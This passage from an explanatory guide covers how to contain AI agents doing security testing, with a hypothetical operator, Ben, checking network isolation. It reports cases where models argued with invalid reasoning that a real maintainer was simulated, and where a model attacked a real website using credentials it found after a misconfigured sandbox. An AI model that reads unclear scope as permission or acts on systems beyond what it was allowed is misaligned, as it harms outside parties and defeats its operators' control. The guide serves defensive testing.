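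If trained restraint is the only safeguard, the model has to interpret the phrase itself. A careful model would ask Ben, but the evidence from the incident gives reason to doubt that models will. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers keep such files too. The researchers suspect that a drive to complete the task biased its reasoning. A model with that bias will tend to read an unclear scope as permission.

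An allowlist works less well on shared infrastructure. If the payroll vendor runs ten customers' systems behind one address, a rule that permits the address permits all ten. A proxy can separate them if each request identifies the customer, but it cannot contain the effects of an attack on the server they share. The same problem arises with a site such as GitHub, where an agent can download tools and also submit changes to strangers' projects. The model's own restraint is useful because it may notice another customer's name and stop, but it is a poor sole defence and doesn't help if the model never sees whose system it is using. Ben should test a separate copy, or get the vendor to agree to an arrangement that protects the other customers.

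Enforcement may catch nothing if the limit itself is misconfigured. Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, ran challenges that it meant to isolate from the internet, but an error left them connected, according to OpenAI. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, and the invented name of one target happened to match a real domain. A model exploited the real website and operated it with credentials it had found. Irregular found no impact beyond that site's own data. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents with a similar cause, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

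The false statement in the instructions also weakened the model's restraint, which in principle should be most valuable here, as the only protection left. A model told it is offline has a reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise. Both safeguards failed because they depended on the same mistaken belief about the network.

Before he starts the agent, Ben can test that belief by running a short program on the agent's machine. The program tries to connect to a harmless outside server that his company owns, the live payroll server and a few other excluded addresses. He also gives invented targets names ending in `.test`, a domain reserved for testing. If any connection succeeds, he fixes the network and repeats the check before giving the agent its first instruction.
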